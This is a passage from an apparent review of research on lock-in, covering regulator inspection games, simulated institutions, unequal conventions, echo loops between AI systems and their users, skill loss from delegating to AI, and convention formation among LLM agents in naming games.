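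The collusion score uses two of the measures that the monitor tracked, market concentration and specialisation, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while restricting competition in some other way. The drop in profits doesn't rule this out, since fines also reduce profits. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the messages, because only firms under the graph received a message about their current standing every round.

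The firms could not lobby for weaker rules, bribe the monitor or vote to abolish it, so the experiment provides no evidence about entrenchment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave rules for safely updating such institutions to future research. A simpler extension would be to switch the graph off halfway through a run. If the firms kept competing, the institution would have moved them into a state that persisted without it.

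### Regulators with their own interests

A real regulator, unlike the governance graph, might get tired or run out of money. Suppose a developer gains 2 by cutting corners and pays a fine of 5 if an inspection reveals it. An inspection costs the regulator 1, and the regulator loses 4 in public blame if it misses a breach. Developers would behave if the regulator always inspected, which would make the inspections a waste, but they would all cut corners if it never did.

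In equilibrium, developers cut corners 25% of the time, because at that rate skipping an inspection costs the regulator an average of 1 in missed breaches, the same as inspecting. The regulator inspects 40% of the time, because the expected fine then equals the developer's gain. If the fine doubles to 10, the regulator inspects only 20% of the time, and developers still cut corners 25% of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection reduces corner-cutting to 12.5%. If the modeller had fixed the inspection rate at 40%, a larger fine would have stopped the corner-cutting.

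A lapse in enforcement can become permanent. Suppose inspectors lose their skills when they stop working, so that resuming inspections costs 5. A regulator that looks only one round ahead will not pay 5 to avoid a loss of 4, even if every developer is cutting corners. One year without a budget could then end inspections for good, even though the rule has not been repealed.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) cites evolutionary game theory models of how a government should reward auditors so that high-quality auditing survives in the market, and of how trust evolves among users, developers and regulators. In the paper's own model, users choose between two AI systems, while the regulator stays in the background and the audit is fixed.

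He presents the systems as genies in a village. Westly, an exaggerated version of an AI system trained on human approval, does whatever makes people feel that their wish has come true. Eastly scores each wish for greed, ego, aggression and deceit, and may refuse or modify it. Villagers can tell afterwards whether a wish really came true, and they talk to one another. Their shared record of harm never shrinks, and every wish uses up some of the village's resources. Villagers occasionally compare genies and switch by the Fermi rule from the previous section.

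Lewis-Sandy proves that, under certain conditions on how readily villagers respond to shared experience, there is a tipping point. Once enough villagers use Eastly, the rest will very probably follow. The proof also requires a minimum number of villagers with independent experience, which is more than ten if the tipping point is 40%. There is also an upper limit on this number, because larger communities take exponentially longer to tip and may run out of resources first. Squaring the resource budget only roughly doubles that limit.

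Once everyone uses Eastly, the village never goes back. Only Westly's wishes add to the record of harm, so the record stops growing and nobody has a new reason to compare the genies. This becomes a trap if the audit measures the wrong things. Lewis-Sandy imagines villagers who tell Eastly they value honesty above all. Eastly then grants a greedy wish because it involves no deceit. The wisher is satisfied, and the village suffers the harm much later.

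The trap is less general than it sounds, because a harmful Eastly spreads only if it is much more useful to individual wishers than Westly, and under the model's basic assumptions it is never more useful. Villagers are also stuck partly because they can choose a genie but cannot change how the audit weighs different harms. Lewis-Sandy acknowledges that the model has no way to correct a bad audit. To test whether bad audits entrench themselves, a modeller would have to let villagers vote on the weights and see whether Eastly's success made them less likely to do so.

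### Choosing which institution gains power

*Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) lets simulated people decide which institutions become powerful. Twenty simulated people play an economic game. Each round, they divide their tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others to take their wealth. Richer players' tokens have more effect. An institution is an extra player that follows a script for charging fees, punishing attacks and redistributing money. It begins with nothing and gains power only if people pay its fees. The simulated people are programs fitted to human play, because Richards and colleagues considered language models poorly suited to this kind of numerical reasoning.

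They first installed a government in a society whose wealth was distributed roughly as in Great Britain. Its Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything, was 0.59. A government designed to balance wealth and equality lowered the index to about 0.20 within 30 rounds and made society 38% richer than it was without a government. Fourteen of the twenty people could gain from such a government, while the other six began with more than 76% of the wealth.

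Richards and colleagues then let people choose between a similar redistributive institution, a proportional institution that paid members back according to the fees they had paid, and no institution. The redistributive institution attracted slightly more members, mostly poor. But the proportional one held 13.9% of society's wealth on average, compared with 3.8% for the redistributive one, and usually won when the two came into conflict. Further experiments offered other pairs of institutions, again over 80 rounds.

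| Institutions on offer | Joined the first | Joined the second | Joined neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Redistributive or proportional** | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| **Higher or lower fees** | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| **More or less vengeful** | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| **Extractive or not** | 87% | 8% | 5% |

The extractive institution attacked people who did not belong to it. Nearly everyone joined for protection, which left it with almost nobody to attack, and society became richer than with any of the other pairs. But if another institution was already powerful, it defended its members and the extractive one did not become strong. Which institution ends up in control can therefore depend on which one gains power first.

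This is path dependence, but Richards and colleagues do not report how often each history led to each outcome. They also did not test whether the extractive institution would keep its members once it stopped attacking outsiders. Members can withhold their fees, but neither they nor the institution can rewrite its script. The simulation can therefore show one institution shutting out another, but not a ruling group changing the rules to stay in power.

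### Unequal customs that last

Some institutions have no official enforcer. Landlords and tenants, for example, may divide a harvest by custom, and the custom lasts because anyone who demands different terms cannot make a deal. The players can change such a rule themselves if enough of them demand something else, so a model can show how entrenched the rule is.

*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) studies customs of this kind between a rich group and a poor one. For example, an equal contract might give a landlord and a tenant 10 each, while an unequal one gives the landlord 14 and the tenant 3. If they demand different contracts, both get nothing. The unequal contract is also inefficient, producing 17 in total instead of 20.

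If people deviate from custom at random, the equal contract lasts longer than the unequal one. With ten landlords and ten tenants, tenants start asking for equal terms once three landlords offer them by mistake. At an error rate of 5%, that many landlords make the mistake about once in 87 periods. To overturn the equal contract, five tenants would have to accept unequal terms by mistake, which happens about once in 16,000 periods. As Hwang and colleagues recount, Peyton Young proved in 1998 that random errors generally favour contracts that are efficient and treat the worse-off side relatively well.

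In this account, landlords bring down a profitable custom through their own mistakes. Hwang and colleagues find that implausible, because historical challenges to unequal customs usually came from the people who suffered under them. They cite a laboratory experiment by Lim and Neary in which participants departed from their best reply about 2% of the time when it was their preferred option and 21% of the time when it was not. In their model, people therefore deviate mainly in the direction that would benefit their own group.

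The next table shows the extreme case, in which only tenants challenge the unequal contract and only landlords challenge the equal one. Each person does so 5% of the time.

| | Tenants who must defy the unequal contract at once | Average wait in periods | Landlords who must defy the equal contract at once | Average wait in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 landlords, 10 tenants** | 6 | 363,000 | 8 | 620 million |
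| **10 landlords, 30 tenants** | 18 | 5 quadrillion | 8 | 620 million |

When landlords and tenants are equal in number, the unequal contract is still easier to overturn than the equal one. But with three tenants for every landlord, the unequal contract lasts millions of times longer, although it is worse for most people and for total output. Hwang and colleagues prove that this reversal happens only if deviations are intentional enough and the poor group is large enough. It can also happen when people deal only with their neighbours. A modeller could use the same game to represent a few AI providers and their many customers.

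The disadvantage of being numerous depends on people acting independently. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real acts of defiance are probably at least weakly correlated. If the thirty tenants belonged to three unions of ten, and each union called on all its members to defy the custom in 5% of periods, two unions defying it in the same period would be enough to change it. The average wait would fall from 5 quadrillion periods to about 138.

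## Modelling feedback between AI systems and their users

People who use the same AI system can influence one another without meeting. Developers train the system partly on what users write, and the system then answers all of them. An opinion can pass from users to the AI and back, and each side may treat the other's agreement as new evidence. Researchers have modelled how this loop could lock in several things, including beliefs, habits, skills and norms.

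### How an echo becomes certainty

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* begins with a mathematical model of beliefs in which one AI and a group of users estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each of them takes a measurement with some random error. Anyone who averaged only their own measurements would eventually get close to the truth. But the users, who do not talk to each other, also tell the AI their current estimates and how sure they are of them. The AI combines these reports with its own measurements, and each user takes its answer into account in the next round.

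In this model, confidence can be expressed as the number of measurements that would justify it. The AI weights each user's confidence by λ₁, and each user weights the AI's confidence by λ₂. If the AI is as confident as someone with 50 measurements and λ₂ is 0.2, a user treats its answer as 10 extra measurements.

Her mistake is to treat those 10 as independent evidence, although the AI learned part of its answer from her. In the next round she reports more confidence than her evidence supports, and the AI makes the same mistake with her report. Suppose every user's confidence rises by one measurement. With 100 users, the AI's confidence then rises by 100λ₁, and each user's rises again by 100λ₁λ₂. If that number is greater than 1, the echo comes back larger than it left and keeps growing. The researchers write *N* for the number of users plus the AI, so the condition for false certainty is

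(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

They prove that the group is certain to converge on the true value at or below this threshold and has no chance of doing so above it. With 100 users, *N* is 101. If trust is 0.1 in both directions, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly on the threshold. The table shows results from the model's equations for 100 users on either side of the threshold.

| Trust in each direction | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | A user's confidence after 20 rounds, in measurements |
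|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 4 | about 1,050,000 |

By then, the users and the AI have taken only 2,020 measurements in total. In the bottom row, a user's own 20 measurements have almost no effect on her beliefs, so new evidence can no longer correct them.

The theorem guarantees that the final belief is wrong, but the error may be small. In the bottom row, the random errors of 100 users largely cancel out in the first few rounds, before the echo dominates. The belief they get stuck with is typically off by less than a tenth of the usual error in a single measurement, so their estimate is far better justified than their certainty. But if the early measurements all erred in the same direction, the group could become certain of a belief that is far from the truth.

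### Which assumptions the result needs

The basic model keeps trust fixed and equal for all users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* extends it by letting trust vary between users and over time. False certainty still follows if trust changes slowly and the sum of λ₁λ₂ over all users always stays above some fixed number greater than 1. The published proof uses a theorem that does not strictly apply to a network centred on a single AI, but the arithmetic of the echo leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that trust between the AI and each user is equal in both directions, at 0.05 for half of the 100 users and 0.2 for the other half. The sum is about 2.1, so the trusting half pulls the cautious half into false certainty too.

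The extension does not cover a collapse in trust. If trust in the bottom row of the table falls from 0.2 to 0.05 in both directions after round 20, the echo shrinks to a quarter of its size every two rounds. By round 40 it has almost disappeared, and the users' beliefs again depend on their measurements. The false certainty therefore does not show hysteresis, because it does not outlast the trust that produced it. It could still last a long time in practice, since users who already agree with the AI have no obvious reason to trust it less.

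The result also depends on everyone remaining unaware that they share evidence. If each user reported only her own measurements, and not what she had learned from the AI, there would be no echo at any level of trust. With trust at 0.2, her confidence after 20 rounds would be equivalent to about 96 measurements instead of a million. This correction would be difficult for real developers to make because they cannot easily tell how much of a user's message came from an earlier answer.

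In the equations, the AI's own measurements are as accurate as a single user's. More accurate measurements would bring the final belief closer to the truth but would not change the threshold, because measurements accumulate steadily while the echo grows exponentially. The threshold would matter less only if the AI also gave its users' opinions less weight. The researchers leave open how the loop interacts with knowledge that AI systems acquire independently and with users who check facts.

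With a million users, mutual trust of just over 0.001 would be enough for false certainty. That makes it look almost unavoidable, but the researchers point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI counted all its users together as one person's worth of evidence, (*N* − 1)λ₁ would equal 1, and false certainty would require users to trust the AI more than themselves.

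### A hundred simulated users and one authority

The same researchers then replaced the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people and an authority they consult. Each person started with an opinion taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. In each round, the authority read and summarised everyone's opinions, and the people revised their opinions according to how much the prompt told them to trust the authority. The people believed the authority was an expert, although it was supposed to take everything it said about the topic from their opinions.

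The simulations ran for 200 rounds on four topics: whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each opinion from 0 to 1 between two opposing views. On every topic the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average of about 0.5 and ended tightly clustered around 0.9.

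The mathematical model does not predict this shift to one side. In the model, beliefs are weighted averages of what people observed, so a balanced group should end up near the middle. The authority may have exaggerated whichever view was slightly more common, or GPT-4.1 Nano may have been biased toward one view, a bias that all 100 simulated people and the authority would have shared.

The main text reports no control condition that could distinguish these explanations. One control would have the people rewrite their opinions for 200 rounds with no authority. If they still converged, the cause would be the language model and not the loop. Another would keep the authority but have it repeat a fixed statement. If opinions converged just as much, the authority's influence on its users would be enough, without it learning from them. The feedback explanation holds only if opinions converge more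 with the full loop than in either control.

Even that would not establish lock-in. The researchers report that convergence on an extreme was robust across eight runs and different topics and starting opinions. To show path dependence, they would also need runs on the same topic to end at different extremes depending on how they began. They would then have to give the people strong contrary evidence after convergence and see whether those people changed their minds. The researchers say they want to run this kind of experiment next.

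### Conversations with ChatGPT

The evidence from real users in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers removed conversations that looked automated, used language models to extract the ideas in the rest, and arranged more than five million of these ideas in a tree of related concepts. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is close to 1 if two concepts chosen at random usually have little in common, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

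Over the period, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell in both groups. The researchers say people may have used the two models for different tasks, but doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

They also checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the website switched to a new version of a model. Other influences on users tend to change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on that date would suggest that the new version was responsible. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. The evidence was weakest for the last GPT-3.5 update, where one alternative measure showed the opposite effect. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced the diversity of each person's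 concepts, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The effect on the main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

The researchers call these results early-stage evidence. They say they do not know why diversity fell at the updates, could not rule out every other cause, and consider a loss of diversity a weaker condition than lock-in. They want randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for only some users.

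A new version differs from the old one in its abilities and manner as well as its training data, and people may simply ask it about different things. To isolate the effect of feedback, a developer would have to compare two updates that differed only in whether they had learned from recent users. The measure also records which ideas people bring up, not what they think of them, so two users who argue opposite sides of the same question add little to the diversity of concepts.

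### A habit of not checking

Feedback between people and AI can affect what people do as well as what they believe. Hila describes five ways of using AI, ranging from working through the reasoning behind every answer to accepting answers by default. People move between them as they notice errors and as their trust and the burden of checking change. Those who mainly want to produce a lot tend to settle on accepting by default, because fluent answers hide mistakes. More careful users may then have to do the same to keep up with colleagues who no longer check.

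Hila assumes this lock-in instead of deriving or simulating it. The rules for moving between habits have no numbers, and Hila orders the payoffs to produce a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same limitation as the archive of unchecked summaries. Hila's separate coordination game about whether colleagues disclose their use of AI is a better candidate for lock-in, because a group can get stuck with either everyone or nobody documenting their sources.

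Hila also adapts Arthur's formula for competing technologies. The value of delegating to AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a benefit for every other person who delegates. Quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

Suppose there are 100 people and delegating takes one unit of effort. Quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 for each delegator, while each delegator adds a benefit of 0.1. Hila gives no formula for checking, so suppose checking is worth 8 plus 0.1 for each person who checks. If everyone checks, each person gets 18. If everyone delegates, quality drops to 5 and each person gets 15. In both cases nobody gains by switching alone, and the group tips into delegation once about 54 people delegate. This is lock-in in the full sense, but it depends on checkers benefiting from one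 another. Without that benefit, checking would always be worth 8 and delegating at least 10, so everyone would delegate regardless of what had happened before.

Hila does not think this outcome is inevitable. A minority of careful users might persist, and widespread delegation could break down if so many errors went unnoticed that nobody could tell good work from bad.

### A skill that fades

People who stop checking may also lose the ability to check. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. One is human skill, *H*, and the other is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, *D*. Skill changes at the rate

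*a*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*,

where *a* is the speed of learning and *b* the speed of forgetting. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill to build on. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. Delegation in turn grows when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds human skill, and when other people delegate.

The equations have two stable states as long as *K* is below 1. People either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. Which state they reach depends on where they start, so Park and colleagues derive the possibility of lock-in from their assumptions about learning and forgetting. The paper's title borrows from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey, much as a better AI can destabilise human skill in this model.

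The claim that skill collapses when *K* passes about 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps at different values of *K*. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when *K* was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.9. The threshold is defined as the point where the curve of average skill against *K* is steepest.

In the equations, the skilled state disappears only when *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the simulated population's collapse at a lower *K* to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary between the skilled and unskilled states. The starting point probably matters at least as much. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. According to the paper's supplement, a population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2% stays close to full skill for every *K* below 1. When Park and colleagues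 varied the speeds of learning, forgetting and adoption, the threshold for collapse stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92, but they did not vary the starting skill in those checks. The exact threshold would matter less for tasks at which AI matches or outperforms experts, because the equations then leave only the unskilled state.

Park and colleagues also recommend that people do 20% of their tasks without AI. When *K* is 0.9, this raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which they describe as preserving 92% more capability. That is still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. In their simulations, people reach that level only if they do 40% of tasks themselves.

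In their model, people can recover a skill about as fast as they forget it, which weakens their case for irreversibility. Losing 95% of a skill through complete delegation takes about 100 time units. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 units without AI to get back to 0.5, but their equation gives about 92 at the same settings, and their separate analysis of recovery times gives 78. These figures also undercut their claim that a society that has delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

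The AI's continued availability keeps people in the unskilled state, because someone with no skill has a reason to delegate to any AI that is better than nothing. If the AI's capability *K* fell from 0.9 to 0.3, people who had already lost their skill would keep delegating, even though a skilled population would never have started relying on such a poor system. This hysteresis suggests that a period without AI would do more to restore skills than a less capable AI would.

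The evidence for the model mostly concerns how fast people forget. In one study that Park and colleagues use, after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies, experienced doctors were 21% less likely to find precancerous growths when they worked without AI. Park and colleagues also fitted the skill equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but neither source tests whether skill collapses at a threshold. They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

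### Norms that move while the AI remembers

A personal AI assistant could also slow changes in its user's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models a society in which everyone has an assistant that learns their values. The assistant estimates its user's values as a running average of their past values, and its advice pulls the user towards that estimate. Experience also pulls the user towards the values that work best in current conditions, which change over time. "Alignment strength" is the paper's term for how strongly the assistant pulls.

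The table uses their equations and default learning speeds. In the second column, norms drift steadily by 0.002 per step. The last column uses an extension in which institutions also adjust to what people value, here at the same speed as people learn from experience.

| Strength of the assistant's pull | How far users lag behind drifting norms | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change | Share of a sudden change that lasts if institutions follow people |
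|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 80 | 1/7 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that when norms drift steadily, any fixed pull increases the total error, and a stronger pull increases it more. An assistant that updates its picture of the user faster does less harm. Users get little warning, because the distance between them and their assistant stays small while both fall behind the norms. In the drifting case, that distance is only 0.02 at any strength of pull, and users would still rely on the assistant more than 99% of the time.

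In the basic model, the assistant's pull delays changes in users' values but does not lock them in. Once conditions stop changing, the assistant catches up with its user, its pull disappears, and the user's values reach the new optimum. In one simulation, a population with a pull of 0.5 is still far from the new norms when the run ends, 120 steps after a large shock. Tomašev and colleagues describe this population as trapped, but at the default learning speeds, a little over a third of the gap would remain at that point and it would still be closing. If norms keep drifting, users could lag so far behind that they never regain their earlier level of welfare, but their values would still move.

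Lasting effects appear when institutions follow people. Tomašev and colleagues show that the whole society then changes more slowly, because assistants hold back users and users hold back institutions. Their equations also imply that part of a one-off change is permanently lost, because people move towards the new norms while institutions move back towards the people, and the two meet in between. With a pull of 0.5, they settle only a seventh of the way to the new norms, whereas the change would have had a much larger effect without the assistants.

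As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence on its user and learns faster whenever the user's values fall behind. In their simulations, this lets the user adapt after a shock. But the assistant needs a measure of the gap between the user's values and those that suit current conditions. The simulation supplies this measure, whereas a real developer would have to estimate it, and so decide which users have outdated values and which are right to resist a change.

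## Using language models as the players

Several simulations in earlier sections used LLM agents that set prices, ran firms or held opinions. A modeller who uses them doesn't have to write a rule for how the agents adjust their behaviour. Their choices depend instead on the model, the wording of the prompt and the program that connects the agents, and changing any of these can create or remove lock-in.

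### From a prompt to a move

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the simulation program has to describe the game again each time it needs a move. The prompt usually contains the rules and payoffs, the agent's recent rounds, its score and the required answer format. The program then extracts the move from the reply, calculates the payoffs and adds the round to the history for the next prompt.

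That record is the agent's only memory. If it covers five rounds, an agent that has met a new convention five times in a row no longer has any record of the old one. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) varies the length of memory in a coordination game on small networks. It excludes unlimited memory because early rounds would then influence choices permanently. The first purchases in Arthur's model have the same lasting influence.

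The modeller also sets the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and at a temperature of 1 the program draws from those probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature *T* above 0, the program first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. At 0, it always takes the most likely word. If a model gives option F a probability of 60% and option J 40%, a temperature of 0.5 raises F's probability to 69%.

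Temperature has a much larger effect on rare moves. An agent that would break a convention 1% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so about once in 9,800 moves at 0.5, and never at 0. Temperature therefore affects exit times in the same way as the error rates in the section on how actors adapt. If a modeller sets it to 0, conventions may last forever simply because no agent can break them by mistake.

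The program also needs a rule for replies it cannot read. If it substitutes the first option, agents that make formatting mistakes will all appear to choose the same thing, which looks like a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a check that substituted a random option instead. Pham and colleagues treat a whole race as contaminated after a single unreadable reply, because the substituted move affects every later round.

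### Studying AI systems or replacing people

The same result can be useful to researchers who study AI systems themselves and misleading to those who use LLM agents in place of people or institutions. Suppose every agent in a simulated market favours whichever product the prompt lists first. This habit is a finding about the real market if companies are about to use the same model as a purchasing agent, but an error if the agents represent human shoppers.

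Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied AI agents as themselves. They placed six identical agents in a small economy for 25 days. Each agent's energy balance fell every day and with every call to the model, and an agent dropped out when its balance reached zero. Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity tasks, of which there were three a day. In some worlds the agents elected a member to assign the tasks. In others they held the same elections, but the program assigned the tasks at random.

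Tasks and energy were divided more unequally in worlds where the winner had real power, and those winners received more tasks than the figureheads. The wording of the prompt seemed to matter less. Removing the instruction to survive hardly changed how often agents helped others who were running out of energy. When Zhang and Shang instead made energy purely symbolic, so that nobody dropped out, transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds. They treated each world as a single observation, although the 12 worlds in the main comparison involved more than 18,000 calls to a model. A whole world is also the right unit for studying lock-in, because every move depends on what happened earlier in that world.

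Using agents as stand-ins for people requires evidence that they behave like people. Bin Tareaf tested 12 open-weight models against published human results in five games. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Eight of the eleven models he could compare made first-round contributions close to those of people, but no model matched people's contributions at the end. This mismatch seriously limits the models' use in research on lock-in, which concerns where a population ends up.

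### Twenty-four agents choose a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025, *Science Advances*) reports the best-known experiment on conventions among LLM agents. In it, 24 copies of the same model played a naming game. At each step, the program picked two agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. If they chose the same letter, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent saw its last five games, including its partners' choices. The program shuffled the list of letters every time.

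The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention the other 22 agents. It included instructions to think step by step, but also to give the choice before the reasons. The program cut off the reply after six tokens (words or parts of words), so no written reasoning could influence the choice. The temperature was 0.5.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matches were rare at first, but every population eventually settled on one letter. For all models except Llama 2, the oldest, this took about 15 population rounds of 24 games each, or about 30 games per agent on average. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did those choosing from all 26 letters.

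The agents chose some letters more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each about half the time, yet most populations settled on M. The table also gives the number of committed agents, which always play the other letter, needed to overturn an established convention.

| | Runs ending on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
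|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The evidence of collective bias is strong for the Llama models and weaker for Claude. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

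The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed experiences. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded. After failing in their first game, they switched to their partner's letter 97% of the time. If agents always did both, two that disagreed would swap letters, and the number using each letter would never change. Agreement therefore depends on how agents respond to longer histories, and with those histories Llama 3.1 agents treated the two letters differently.

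Two agents may each fail in their first game, switch letters, and then fail again with each other. The one that has just played Q will play M next with a probability of 85%, and the one that has just played M will play it again with a probability of 55%. On average, 1.4 of them will play M next time, up from one this time. Such gains accumulate as the agents keep meeting, although no agent preferred M at the start.

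### Which conventions were locked in?

In the naming game, whether different histories lead to different end states depends on the model and on which letters the players choose between. Llama 3 populations chose M over Q in all 40 runs, which gives no sign of path dependence. Given F and J, they settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, so early chance events could decide the outcome.

The critical mass is the smallest committed share that makes the rest switch. To measure it, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added agents committed to a new letter. For most models, the new letter had to win within 30 population rounds. Some smaller groups might have succeeded with more time, so these figures, like exit times, depend on the length of the experiment. The largest critical mass was 67%, which is a majority even though the committed group is called a minority.

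The result for Llama 3.1 matters most for lock-in. When all its agents had only Q in memory, the population immediately moved to M, even though no agent was promoting M. A researcher who tested only the other three models would have concluded that either letter could become a stable convention.

Llama 3.1's responses to shorter histories suggest why this happened. After two successes with Q, an agent tried M 1.1% of the time, but after two successes with M, it tried Q about 0.1% of the time. Bergin and Lipman showed that unequal error rates like these can decide which convention survives. In their models the modeller chooses the rates, but here the rates depended on the language model and the temperature, so Flint Ashery and colleagues had to measure them.

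The evidence that the other conventions were stable is limited. Flint Ashery and colleagues write that populations keep to an established convention indefinitely, but for one model they ran the test only three times. Even if populations abandoned their convention in 63% of such runs, there would be a 5% chance that none did so in three runs.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that path dependence weakens as populations grow. They measured a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then had a program draw moves from those probabilities, which made it practical to simulate very large populations. Their agents chose between pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", 63% of the smallest populations settled on "African", but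 all of the largest did. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In two of the larger Llama 3.1 cases, the agents often reached no agreement.

Chance evens out and the underlying preference determines the outcome, as in Arthur's model when buyers influence one another only weakly. It may therefore be impossible to move a large population of identical agents off a convention that it was always going to adopt. Changing the early events would not alter the outcome, though using a different language model might. When the options were "her" and "his", for example, populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", while populations of two other models settled on "her", although the individual agents had almost identical preferences.

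Follow-up studies from 2026 have examined chance and networks, but there is little evidence on newer models. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), which uses GPT-4o for its main illustration, also reports that larger populations suppress random drift. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs agents on networks for up to 100,000 population rounds, but uses the same four models as Flint and colleagues, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The critical masses in the table may not apply to the models companies deploy now.

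### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Language models are trained on a great deal of game theory. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming game cannot show whether agents are forming a convention or reproducing published results. They showed 14 models the game's prompt and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the players would converge on one choice.

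Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, since a model could still recognise its structure. A completely new game might help, but researchers would have to invent one that captures some interesting human behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a success, the experiment's code cuts an agent's list of letters to the one that matched, which would make agreement trivial.

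In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. The rule also acts only within pairs, and different pairs first agree on different letters, so the population would never agree if every agent kept its first successful letter.

They then asked the models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population. The models always answered one opponent, so it is unlikely that the agents were acting out a population-wide result they had read about. A memorised rule to keep a successful convention would also have made the agents resist the committed minorities, and it would not explain why Llama 3.1 gave up Q.

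The reply makes a memorised ending implausible, but the agents' habits could still come from the literature. A model that had learned from textbooks to match its recent partners would also give in to a committed minority. Llama 3.1's switch is better evidence against simple repetition, because its agents abandoned a letter that was succeeding. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes further departures from the classic game, in which a listener adds an unfamiliar word to its list but drops all other words when it hears a familiar one. LLM listeners sometimes reject a word they already have, or accept an unfamiliar one and discard the rest.

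The purpose of the simulation determines how much the origin of these habits matters. If a company's AI agents run on the same model as the agents in an experiment, they will have the same training data, so a convention based on imperfectly recalled game theory would be just as real in practice. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they study AI agents in their own right, which protects their main result from much of the criticism. The criticism is more damaging when agents stand in for people who have never read the research. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people can be contaminated too, and cite a finding that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

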